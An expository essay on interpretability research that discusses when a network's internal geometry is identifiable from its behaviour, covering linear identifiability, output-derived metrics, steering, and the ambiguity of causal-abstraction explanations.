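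Even a change that preserves every angle can matter to someone working with a model's internals. Sweeney tested a small add-on that gave one language model 94.5% accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy fell to 62.2% when the add-on was used in a model that behaved identically but had its coordinates reordered and some signs reversed. It rose to 94.4% once Sweeney applied the same reordering and reversals to the add-on.

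The rules in the table cover changes that the weights can cancel within a fixed architecture, but other networks can also compute the same function. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), for example, describes how to rescale the residual stream by a different amount at each depth. The rescaling requires an extra multiplication on the path that carries the stream between blocks, so the new network computes the same function but, as the paper acknowledges, has a different architecture.

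### Why some axes are special

If every rotation of a layer were equally good, a single unit's activation would correspond to an arbitrary direction. Researchers call the axes of a space privileged if something makes them different from other directions.

ReLUs do this by acting on each unit separately. Godfrey and colleagues proved that the changes a ReLU layer permits are exactly those that reorder the units, rescale each by a positive factor, or both. They also counted how many units in an image classifier responded to a recognisable concept. The number fell when they rotated the activations of an ordinary network, but not when they rotated those of a version without a ReLU at that point.

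*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a stronger result about pairs of ReLU networks. Suppose a linear map, plus a constant if necessary, turns one network's activations into the other's at two neighbouring layers. Suppose also that the task uses every unit, meaning that each unit switches between zero and positive values on some inputs and affects the next layer. Then the units in the earlier layer match one to one, apart from their scale. The proof relies on the kink in a ReLU's output where its input crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove a kink, so the two networks must have their kinks in the same places.

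They also argue that in the smallest networks able to solve a hard task, agreement at the last layer extends back to the earlier ones. If that is right, harder tasks allow fewer rival representations. But as with the smallest automaton for a language, we can infer little from the result about networks with many more units than they need.

In large models, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. There was no obvious reason for its axes to be special, since no ReLU acts on its coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. They replaced its normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained. They then rotated the whole model. Its performance barely changed, but the extreme values disappeared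 because the rotation spread them over many coordinates.

The model's function therefore didn't depend on these axes. Elhage and colleagues tentatively blamed Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) supports this dependence on the axes. Rotating the weight space slowed Adam's training of GPT-2 by 16% and of an image model by 96%.

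Training can favour one of several networks that behave identically. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports a related objection by Simon Kornblith and colleagues to treating all invertible linear changes as equivalent. They pointed out that these changes may preserve a trained network's function, but the resulting networks are not equivalent under training. For example, weight decay penalises weights of 8 and ½ more than weights of 2 and 2, so it removes much of the freedom to rescale ReLUs.

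In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the axes of the residual stream matter in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate in one model with the most similar coordinate in another, using the activations for 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. This drop is small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs of models, and before training the drop was close to zero. A rotation chosen to maximise the match matched the models far better than the original axes did. So the coordinates are not arbitrary, but most of what the models share is not aligned with them.

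### Existence or universality?

Philosophers distinguish between having at least one rival and allowing every rival, and that distinction applies here too. For many networks, it is easy to prove that at least one rival exists. Stretching one active unit of a ReLU layer, as in network B, changes the distances between activations but keeps the architecture and the complete input-output function. The same construction works on the values in an attention head in today's language models.

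The proof doesn't extend to every part of a network. The changes in the table preserve all distances and angles in the residual stream, so if the stream places Paris closer to Lyon than to Berlin, it still does after any of these changes. Some other change might alter this ordering without altering the network's behaviour.

The universality claim, that any layout could replace any other, is false even for linear networks. If two cities have the same activations, no later weights can give them different answers. A weaker claim is that any layout will do if it keeps the necessary information. The elephant comes close to establishing this for linear networks, but with ReLUs it depends on what else in the network may change to compensate. If we can add a linear step after the ReLUs and another to reverse it, the first step can be any invertible linear map. But if the architecture must stay the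 same, even a rotation can be impossible to compensate for.

Reichenbach's theorem θ depends on what may count as a universal force, much as the results of Braun, Godfrey and their colleagues depend on which operations a network's architecture contains. The limit is less open to dispute for neural networks, because an engineer can say exactly what those operations are.

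## What does behaviour fix about a representation?

An engineer can list the internal changes to a network that keep its architecture and leave its behaviour the same, but networks with different architectures can also behave identically. For the last layer of a language model, one theorem covers all architectures. If two models give every word the same probability after every text, then under fairly mild conditions an invertible linear map turns the final activations of one into those of the other.

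In other words, the complete input-output function makes the final activations identifiable up to an invertible linear map. How much this tells us depends on the maps it leaves open, because a larger set of maps preserves fewer properties. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, compare three sets:

| Maps left open | What they all preserve | What they can change |
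|---|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Straight lines, midpoints, the number of dimensions | Angles and distances |
| Similarity: rotations, reflections, shifts and scaling by the same factor in every direction | Angles and ratios of distances as well | Overall scale |
| Isometry: rotations, reflections and shifts | Distances as well | Position and orientation |

Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity is a property of the particular weights, and not of the model, if a change to the weights can alter it while preserving the function. By this standard, a cosine similarity that falls from 0.71 to 0.32 when someone stretches one axis is not a property of the model.

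### The last layer of a language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For each token y it has a list of output weights, g(y), and for each text x it computes a list of final activations, f(x). The dot product of the two lists is the token's score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

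where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the theorem for models of this form. Their proof compares the probabilities of two tokens, a and b. The sum cancels, which leaves

log [p(a|x) / p(b|x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

The left-hand side depends only on behaviour, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for the activations. If we know the output weights, enough pairs determine the activations.

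Suppose there are three tokens and two final activations. After some text, the probabilities of a, b and c are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the log ratios of a to c and of b to c are 1.39 and 0.69. In one model, g(a) − g(c) is (1, 0) and g(b) − g(c) is (0, 1), so the activations must be (1.39, 0.69). In another model with the same probabilities, these differences are (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the activations must be (1.04, 0.35). If the first model's activations are (x, y), the second model's are (x − y/2, y/2). This linear map is the same for every text because the output weights do not depend on the text.

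The theorem requires what Roeder and colleagues call a diversity condition. The differences between output weights must span the space of final activations, which requires at least one more token than there are final activations. GPT-2 easily has enough tokens, with about 50,000 and far fewer final activations. The two models must have the same tokens and the same number of final activations, but their earlier layers can differ completely. The result closely resembles the theorem about minimal linear systems, which are also unique up to an invertible change of coordinates.

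Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed the diversity condition. Suppose a model has a third final activation that the output weights ignore. Another model with the same next-token probabilities could store the square of the first activation there, and no linear map would then relate the two complete sets of activations. Marconato and colleagues proved that two models have the same next-token probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their activations that contribute to the scores. The number of dimensions in this part is therefore an invariant, even if one model has more activations than the other.

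Some properties therefore hold in all behaviourally identical models or in none. For example, suppose a linear probe on a model's final activations for a text can predict how the model would answer if someone added the question "Is the text written in English?" If the probe relies only on the part of those activations that contributes to the output probabilities, a similar probe will work on every model with the same probabilities.

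Behaviour explains only some of the regularities that researchers find. In many models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". When one model has this property, the theorem guarantees it in behaviourally identical models only within the contributing part. Yet researchers often see such parallels when they plot the directions in which activations vary most, without first removing the non-contributing part. Marconato and colleagues point out that large variations in that part would dominate these plots and hide the pattern. They suggest that the training algorithm, the architecture or the number of activations keeps those variations small.

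### Nearly equal outputs

The theorem requires two models to have exactly the same probabilities, which separately trained models almost never do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that when the probabilities are only nearly equal, the models' representations may not be even approximately linearly related.

They measured the difference between two probability distributions, p and q, by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p. It is zero if p and q are the same, and standard training reduces the divergence between the data and the model. An image classifier's activations might form one cluster per label, with each cluster pointing towards its label's output weights. A second classifier could have the same clusters in a different order. Both would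 choose the same label for each image but disagree about which wrong labels are most probable. Lengthening all the output weights would make both classifiers more confident and shrink the probabilities of the wrong labels. The KL divergence between the two classifiers would then approach zero, although their activations had not changed.

In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the output weights from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never rose above 0.001.

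They found a similar rearrangement in two classifiers they had trained on the same small photographs. The cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one classifier and between cars and horses in the other. The two performed almost equally well, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This example is weaker than the proof because the classifiers' outputs were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 between them.

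Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that if two models' scores are close enough on average, their final activations must be nearly linearly related. Comparing scores is stricter than comparing probabilities, because a drop in a label's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million hardly affects the KL divergence but changes the scores a lot.

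A small KL divergence also limits the difference in scores if no probability is below some minimum τ, but the limit is too loose to be useful. The squared difference can be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. The information that determines the final activations is therefore largely in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which someone who only reads a model's answers would almost never see.

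This matters when engineers train a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher". In experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, students that copied the teacher's scores kept more of its linear structure than students that minimised the KL divergence.

All these results concern the last layer. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues described the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem.

### Deriving a metric from the outputs

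An invertible linear map can change any distance between activations, so the theorems do not supply a metric. But a language model's outputs are probabilities, and probabilities have a natural metric of their own. If each probability p changes by a small amount δp, the Fisher-Rao metric gives the change a squared length of

Σ (δp)² / p.

Dividing by p gives more weight to changes in the probabilities of rare outcomes. With two outcomes, a small change to a probability near 1% is about five times as long as the same change to a probability near 50%.

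By Chentsov's theorem, the Fisher-Rao metric is the only one, apart from an overall scale, that is unaffected by transformations that preserve statistical information. Suppose a model prints each token in red or blue according to a coin toss. The colour carries no information about the text, so the Fisher-Rao length of a change stays the same. Under Pythagoras's rule, the squared length would halve, because each change in a token's probability is split equally between its red and blue versions.

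We can carry this metric back to any layer by measuring a small change in the activations by its effect on the output probabilities. Mathematicians call the result a pullback. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, writes it as

G = JᵀHJ.

J is a table of how much each final activation responds to a small change in each activation of the chosen layer. H is the Fisher-Rao metric expressed in terms of the final activations, and it equals the covariance of the tokens' output weights under the model's probabilities. A small change δh has squared length δhᵀGδh, and the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately

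½ δhᵀGδh.

A model with only two tokens makes this concrete. Let p be the probability of the first token and let w be the difference between the two tokens' output weights, so that the log odds are w·h. A small step δh changes p by p(1 − p)(w·δh). With two outcomes, the Fisher-Rao formula gives a squared length of (δp)²/(p(1 − p)), which is p(1 − p)(w·δh)². Hence

G = p(1 − p)wwᵀ.

If w is (2, 1) and p is ½, three steps compare as follows:

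| Step | Length under Pythagoras's rule | Length under G | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | p rises to 0.55 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | p rises to 0.525 |
| (0.1, −0.2) | 0.22 | 0 | none |

For the first step, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.00500, compared with the exact value of 0.00499. The last step, like every step that leaves the log odds unchanged, is orthogonal to w, so its length under G is zero.

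The metric also varies from place to place. The step (0.1, 0) is a fifth as long where p is 0.99, because it changes a confident model's output less. While the finite radius of Poincaré's disc was infinitely long for its inhabitants, an infinite line of activations in the direction of w has a total length of only π.

These lengths survive a change of coordinates. If someone replaces h by Ah and adjusts the later weights to compensate, J becomes JA⁻¹ and G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹. The step δh becomes Aδh, and its squared length is

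(Aδh)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹)(Aδh) = δhᵀGδh.

For example, tripling the first activation in the two-token model turns the step (0.1, 0) into (0.3, 0) and w into (⅔, 1). The log odds still change by 0.2, so the length is the same.

### Tests on language models

Picozzi checked the formula by making small changes to the activations of 11 language models, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. Over 99 measurements, the median ratio of the actual KL divergence to the predicted one was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224. Calculus guarantees the formula for small enough steps, so these results mainly confirm that Picozzi calculated G correctly and used small enough steps.

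A more demanding test involved features, which are patterns of activation that a separate program had extracted from one model. Picozzi removed active features one at a time, 303 times. The ranking of the removals by predicted effect matched the ranking by actual effect almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997. Ranking them by how strongly each feature was active also worked well, but less so, with a correlation of 0.896.

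Picozzi also compared ten models of different designs, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, he calculated the Fisher-Rao distance between the next-token probabilities for every pair of 200 text passages, then measured how strongly these distances correlated between models. The average correlation was 0.88. When he used the cosine distance between activations instead, it was 0.62 for a middle layer and 0.61 for the last layer.

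The figure of 0.88 compares the models' outputs, not their internal metrics. Models that have all learned to predict the same kind of text should have similar outputs, and Picozzi proves that accurate prediction forces this kind of agreement. The 0.62 agreement between activation distances is more surprising, because behaviour doesn't require any. When Picozzi applied random invertible maps to the activations, this agreement declined while the outputs stayed the same. The 0.62 must therefore come from something the models share in their training or design.

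Picozzi's metric is also useful for steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to make it, for example, prefer true statements. Picozzi used G to find the change that achieves a given effect while disturbing the other outputs least. When he steered models in many small steps, this method caused 11 to 127 times less total disturbance than one based on Pythagoras's rule.

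This method also requires choosing a second metric, R. G gives some directions a length of zero or nearly zero, so Picozzi adds a small multiple of R to keep the calculation stable. If R is transformed along with the coordinates, the recommended step stays the same. But in the experiments R was Pythagoras's rule in each model's own coordinates, and applying that rule again after a change of coordinates gives a substantially different step. The step therefore still depends partly on the choice of coordinates, which G was supposed to prevent.

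### Other ways to choose a geometry

Researchers often steer a model by training a linear probe for a concept and adding the probe's weights to the activations to strengthen that concept. Yao and colleagues object that a probe's weights and a step in activation space transform differently. If someone triples the first activation, the step (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (⅓, 1) to give the same reading. Translating one into the other requires an inner product, the rule that determines lengths and angles. An earlier proposal, the causal inner product, was meant to solve this problem.

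Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed the causal inner product in 2024. It makes two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, as a word's gender and language can. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), it brings probing and steering into one geometric framework. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a matrix A that acts on the tokens' output weights while its inverse transpose acts on the final activations. Every choice of A gives the same output probabilities, so the model's behaviour does not determine A. A is instead chosen to make independent concepts orthogonal, so it depends on which concepts people regard as independent.

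*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, starts from the output probabilities. It describes each final state of a model both by its activations and by the probability-weighted average of the tokens' output weights. The researchers argue that a probe's weights belong with the second description. Their method, dual steering, therefore adds the probe's weights to this average and finds the activations that correspond to the result. They prove that, among activations that give the probe a chosen reading, dual steering finds those whose outputs are closest to the originals in KL divergence, if such activations exist.

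The two descriptions have different straight lines, so the midpoint between two texts depends on the description. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 79%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 20% after one text, and swaps the figures for the two cities after another. Halfway between the two sets of activations, "the" has a probability of 53%, because this midpoint favours tokens that are fairly likely after both texts. Halfway between the two averages, "the" stays at 20% and each city gets 40%.

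So even after the outputs have fixed a metric, there is still a choice of connection, the rule for which paths count as straight, as in the geometric trinity of gravity. Both connections that Park and colleagues use have no curvature or torsion but don't preserve lengths, like the connection in the symmetric teleparallel theory. The theories of gravity offer rival explanations of the same motion, but these two connections give different paths, and an engineer who steers along one will get different outputs on the way than along the other.

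Metrics derived from outputs are also useful for generative models, which turn a short list of hidden numbers into data such as an image. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained such models repeatedly on measurements of gene activity in cells in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*. The same groups of cells appeared each time, but the distances between groups changed. The researchers propose measuring a path through the hidden numbers by the length of the path it produces in the data. They prove that two models with the same distribution of data then agree on all distances and angles. The proof assumes that the models can produce the same set of data and that different lists of hidden numbers always produce different data. It also assumes that the function from hidden numbers to data is smooth and flattens no direction.

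Syrota and colleagues still have to choose a metric for the data, usually Pythagoras's rule. This moves the convention from the hidden numbers to the data, where a biologist may have better reasons to prefer one metric to another. Chentsov's theorem narrows the choice when the outputs are probabilities, but it doesn't apply to a list of gene measurements.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) discuss models that predict how a scene will change if someone acts on it. They imagine a robot that has to move a red block on a table that also holds a blue one. One model might store the red block first and another the blue block first, but both would make the same predictions once their labels for actions were changed to match. Kori and Russo therefore specify which differences don't matter for each part of a model, rather than looking for a metric. These differences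 include the order of the objects and any invertible linear change, plus a shift, to the numbers that describe an object, so the distances between those numbers are not fixed.

Observation alone may not identify causes. If two blocks always move together, researchers may have to push one to learn which block moves the other. Kori and Russo conclude that researchers should ignore as many differences as they can without affecting the predictions, interventions or decisions they care about. Identifiability then depends on the model's purpose. Their paper offers a framework and leaves its rigorous development to future work.

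### Does the metric describe anything inside the network?

A critic could object that the pullback metric G only redescribes behaviour, and this is correct for the activations that inputs actually produce. When one photograph gradually changes into another, the activations in a middle layer trace a path, and so do the output probabilities. The two paths have the same length by the definition of G, so measuring the activation path adds no information beyond the outputs.

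The metric does contain information that behaviour doesn't, because it also describes activations that no input produces. For example, two networks might share a layer that always stores the same number in two units. One network reads only the first unit, while the other reads the average of the two. Their activations and outputs are the same for every input. Raising both units by 1 has the same effect in both networks, but raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 changes only the first network's output, so their metrics differ. Someone can discover this difference only by reading the later weights or intervening on the activations. Whatever G contains beyond a redescription of behaviour therefore depends on the network's internals.

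The same idea suggests an answer to the puzzle about network B, whose map of the cities could be described either as distorted or as accurate with unequal scales. Suppose we measure a small step in a city's activations by the average squared change in the distances that the network prints. If half the questions compare the city with places due east or west and the other half with places due north or south, the squared length of the step is proportional to Δx² + Δy² in network A and to (Δx/3)² + Δy² in network B. B's map is exact under the second metric, so this measure favours the description with unequal scales.

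However, this result depends on the questions. If nine in ten are about places to the east or west, a step north in network A counts as a third as long as an equal step east, even though the weights and the Earth are unchanged. A metric derived from outputs shows which differences matter for a set of questions, and it matches the geography only if the questions cover all directions evenly.

A metric also doesn't give a pattern its content. Picozzi accepts that G measures the consequences of a feature, not what the feature represents. Syrota and colleagues make a related point with a trivial example, a rule that sets the distance between any two different points to 1. All equivalent models agree on this distance, but it reveals almost nothing about them. A geometry can therefore be identifiable without being informative.

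The critic's objection would be less convincing to someone who holds the dynamics-first view of spacetime, on which the metric codifies how matter behaves but does not explain it. On a similar view of networks, G would be a good candidate for a representation's geometry precisely because it summarises how the outputs respond. The researchers who derive these metrics do not seem to invoke this view, though Marconato and colleagues compare their search for shared properties to the principle that physical laws should not depend on coordinates.

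The parallel with physics is weaker than it looks, because rods and clocks of every material measure the same spacetime metric, while one network can have a different metric for each kind of question. If a network that answers questions about distance also had to name the country a city is in, a small move within that country would have a length near zero in the metric for country questions, but not in the metric for distance questions. Pitts's version of Nordström's theory, in which matter responds to one metric and gravity partly to another, is a closer match to such a network than general relativity is.

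A network can also contain information that its outputs don't reflect. If network B had the unused spare units from the first section, G would give every change to them a length of zero, but anyone who opened the network could still read the cities' exact coordinates there. In contrast, a physicist who holds the dynamics-first view can deny that spacetime has a further geometry to which no matter responds, since nobody could detect it.

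## Does reading every weight and activation settle what is represented?

Someone who reads the weights of network B can see that it differs from network A but may still not know what either network is doing. An explanation should identify the intermediate quantities a network computes and how it gets from one to the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body but might still not understand the body.

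### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either is true.

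Researchers look for the network's own method from two directions. Some search for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when they delete everything else, and then work out what its units compute. Others start with an algorithm and search for activations that behave like its intermediate results. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on the XOR network, and each left two questions open:

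| Question | What they found |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the work? | 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own |
| What do the units in a given circuit compute? | Each circuit had 536 consistent readings on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | They tested two, and both fitted perfectly |
| Where in the network is a given algorithm? | The two algorithms had 159 perfect placements between them |

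In total, a network of seven units had 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

Two readings can fit the same activations, even in a single unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count every activation above 0.5 as "true", the unit computes OR. If we set the threshold at 1.5 instead, it computes AND. Later layers might use only whether the activation exceeds one of these thresholds, or they might use all three values.

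Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

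The circuit counts are so high partly because the test is lenient. A part of the network can produce the right outputs on its own without being the part that produces them in the full network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The network still works if one of them is removed, so A alone, B alone and the two together all pass as circuits. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help to choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable. But if someone sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas an explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the one with both.

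Interventions can therefore remove some of the ambiguity, but they did not remove all of it in the XOR network, where the 159 placements had already passed a test based on interventions.

### Is it enough to predict and control?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several valid explanations may not be a problem for people who want to predict and control a network. An engineer deciding which activations to change can use any explanation that correctly predicts the result of changing them. In one dispute they describe, Makelov and colleagues objected that some interventions work by activating pathways that are normally dormant, so explanations based on those interventions misrepresent how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still predicted and controlled the network's behaviour. Both sides could be right, because they wanted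 different things from an explanation.

Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics. Méloux and colleagues point out that its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

However, two explanations that predict every tested intervention may disagree about an untested one. This is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one for someone who wants to rely on a model in unfamiliar situations.

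### Swapping activations between two inputs

The usual test of whether a network follows a given algorithm comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables.

Consider a task with four items, in which the answer is yes if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. To test whether a network stores the result for the first pair, a researcher needs two inputs. Let the base input be red, red, blue, green and the source input be red, blue, green, green. The right answer to each is no, since one pair matches and the other doesn't. An interchange intervention then has five steps:

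1. Run the algorithm on the source input and note its result for the first pair, which is "no match".
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but replace its result for the first pair with "no match". Now neither pair counts as a match, so the algorithm answers yes.
3. Run the network on the source input and record the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair.
4. Run the network on the base input, overwrite the same activations with the recorded ones and let the later layers finish.
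5. Check whether the network also answers yes.

Neither input would normally produce a yes, so this answer is good evidence that the swapped activations carry the result for the first pair. The researcher repeats the test for many pairs of inputs. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which its output matches the algorithm's.

A network may spread one result over many units, in which case no single unit is the right one to swap. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, to translate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and translate back with φ⁻¹. Training adjusts φ so that the swaps give the right answers as often as possible. Translating, swapping and translating back has the same form as Anderson's recipe for rival theories of mental imagery, f·T·f⁻¹, and an alignment map can likewise hide the difference between two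 algorithms.

### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that interchange interventions cannot tell algorithms apart if φ can be any invertible map. Any algorithm that solves a task then has a perfect alignment with any network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can
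- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network gives the right answer for every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for large models, though they accept that the second and third can fail.

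An invented network, much simpler than anything in the proof, shows what the map can do. The network computes whether two binary digits match. In one layer, the first unit already holds the answer (1 for yes, −1 for no), and the second holds a number that identifies the input. The output depends only on the first unit.

An algorithm for this task could store the two digits separately and then compare them. The network does not do this in the layer we are looking at, because it has already made the comparison. But a suitable map can bend the plane so that each point lands on the pair of digits that produced it:

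| Digits | Activations | After the map φ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | yes |
| 0 and 1 | (−1, 2) | (0, 1) | no |
| 1 and 0 | (−1, 3) | (1, 0) | no |
| 1 and 1 | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | yes |

Suppose the base input is 0 and 1, the source input is 1 and 0, and we replace the base's first digit with the source's. The algorithm now compares 1 with 1 and outputs yes. In the network, φ turns (−1, 2) into (0, 1), the swap changes this to (1, 1), and φ⁻¹ turns it into (1, 4). The first unit is now 1, so the network also outputs yes. Their outputs match for every other swap too, so the algorithm gets a perfect score.

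This score comes from the map, which works as a lookup table that matches activations to inputs. The map sends each altered pair of digits to activations that already contain the right answer. The later weights never use the two digits separately.

No linear map could achieve this. Giving the input 0 and 0 the first digit of 1 and 1 should change the answer from yes to no, and so should giving 1 and 1 the first digit of 0 and 0. But a linear map would change the activations by equal and opposite amounts in the two cases, so it could not lower the first unit's activation in both. As with Reichenbach's theorem θ, whether every alternative is available depends on what is allowed to compensate for the change.

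### Perfect scores for random networks

The theorem does not cover networks that fail at the task, but Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps can align algorithms with those too. They used several Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, and sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

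Only the two larger models learned this task. Yet the algorithm scored 100% on models of every size while their weights were still random, when the map was made from a small reversible neural network. In a smaller network for the task with matching pairs, the most complex map scored over 80% before the network was trained.

A random network has not learned who should receive the coin. But its activations still differ from sentence to sentence, so a flexible map can learn to read the order of the names from them. It can also learn which activations make the random later layers produce a particular name. The map has therefore learned the task. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, and the network answers as badly as before.

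In practice, flexible maps did not align every algorithm. Sutter and colleagues tested one for the matching task that copies the whole first item, then works out the answer from the copy in one step. Its score stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small, since the activations did appear to contain the item.

### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear maps but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

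A network might also store information non-linearly. For instance, it could record "yes" as activations close to zero and "no" as activations far from zero in any direction. A linear map could not isolate this variable, even if later layers used it. In the matching task, the score for linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, but non-linear maps still scored almost perfectly there. Whether the third layer "contains" the result for each pair therefore depends on which maps we allow.

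Even the linear maps in these experiments depend on a metric, because Sutter and colleagues used only maps that preserve lengths and angles. Suppose a layer stores two variables along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Such a map can turn these into two separate coordinates. Tripling the first activation and adjusting the later weights to compensate, as in network B, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but changes the directions to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are only 37° apart. No map that preserves angles can turn these into separate coordinates. Allowing every invertible linear map would solve this particular problem.

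Another remedy is to penalise complicated maps. The complexity a map needs seems informative, since non-linear maps with only one or two layers eventually gave perfect scores on the trained model but not on the random one. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, such as whether to prefer a linear map that scores 90% or an eight-layer map that scores 100%. Researchers debated the same question about probes and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it.

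Testing on unseen data is more promising. The maps for the sentence task scored well on new sentences with familiar names, but poorly when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in training. This is what one would expect if the maps had memorised how the network responds to particular names. However, such tests cannot distinguish between explanations that generalise equally well. The XOR task has only four distinct inputs, apart from random noise, so there is little unseen data that could separate its thousands of explanations.

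### Comparing a network with a random one

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for neural networks. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies whose weights are random. The p-value is

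p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. What the comparison tests depends on how the networks are randomised. For example, keeping the early layers and randomising only the later ones tests what the later layers add.

*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, a language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only at the middle layers. Much of the information is already in the words themselves, and random layers preserve it.

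The eight-layer alignment maps in the sentence task would fail the same control. Random models score 100% with them, so a trained model cannot score higher, whatever algorithm it follows.

Beating a random network is evidence that training produced something relevant, but two competing explanations may both beat it, so this doesn't show which is right. *The Dead Salmons* calls this kind of correction "a low bar". It proposes that researchers also state which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider and how they measure error. Adding questions can only narrow the set of explanations that answer them all exactly, as the interventions on units A and B did. If several explanations remain, researchers should report them all.

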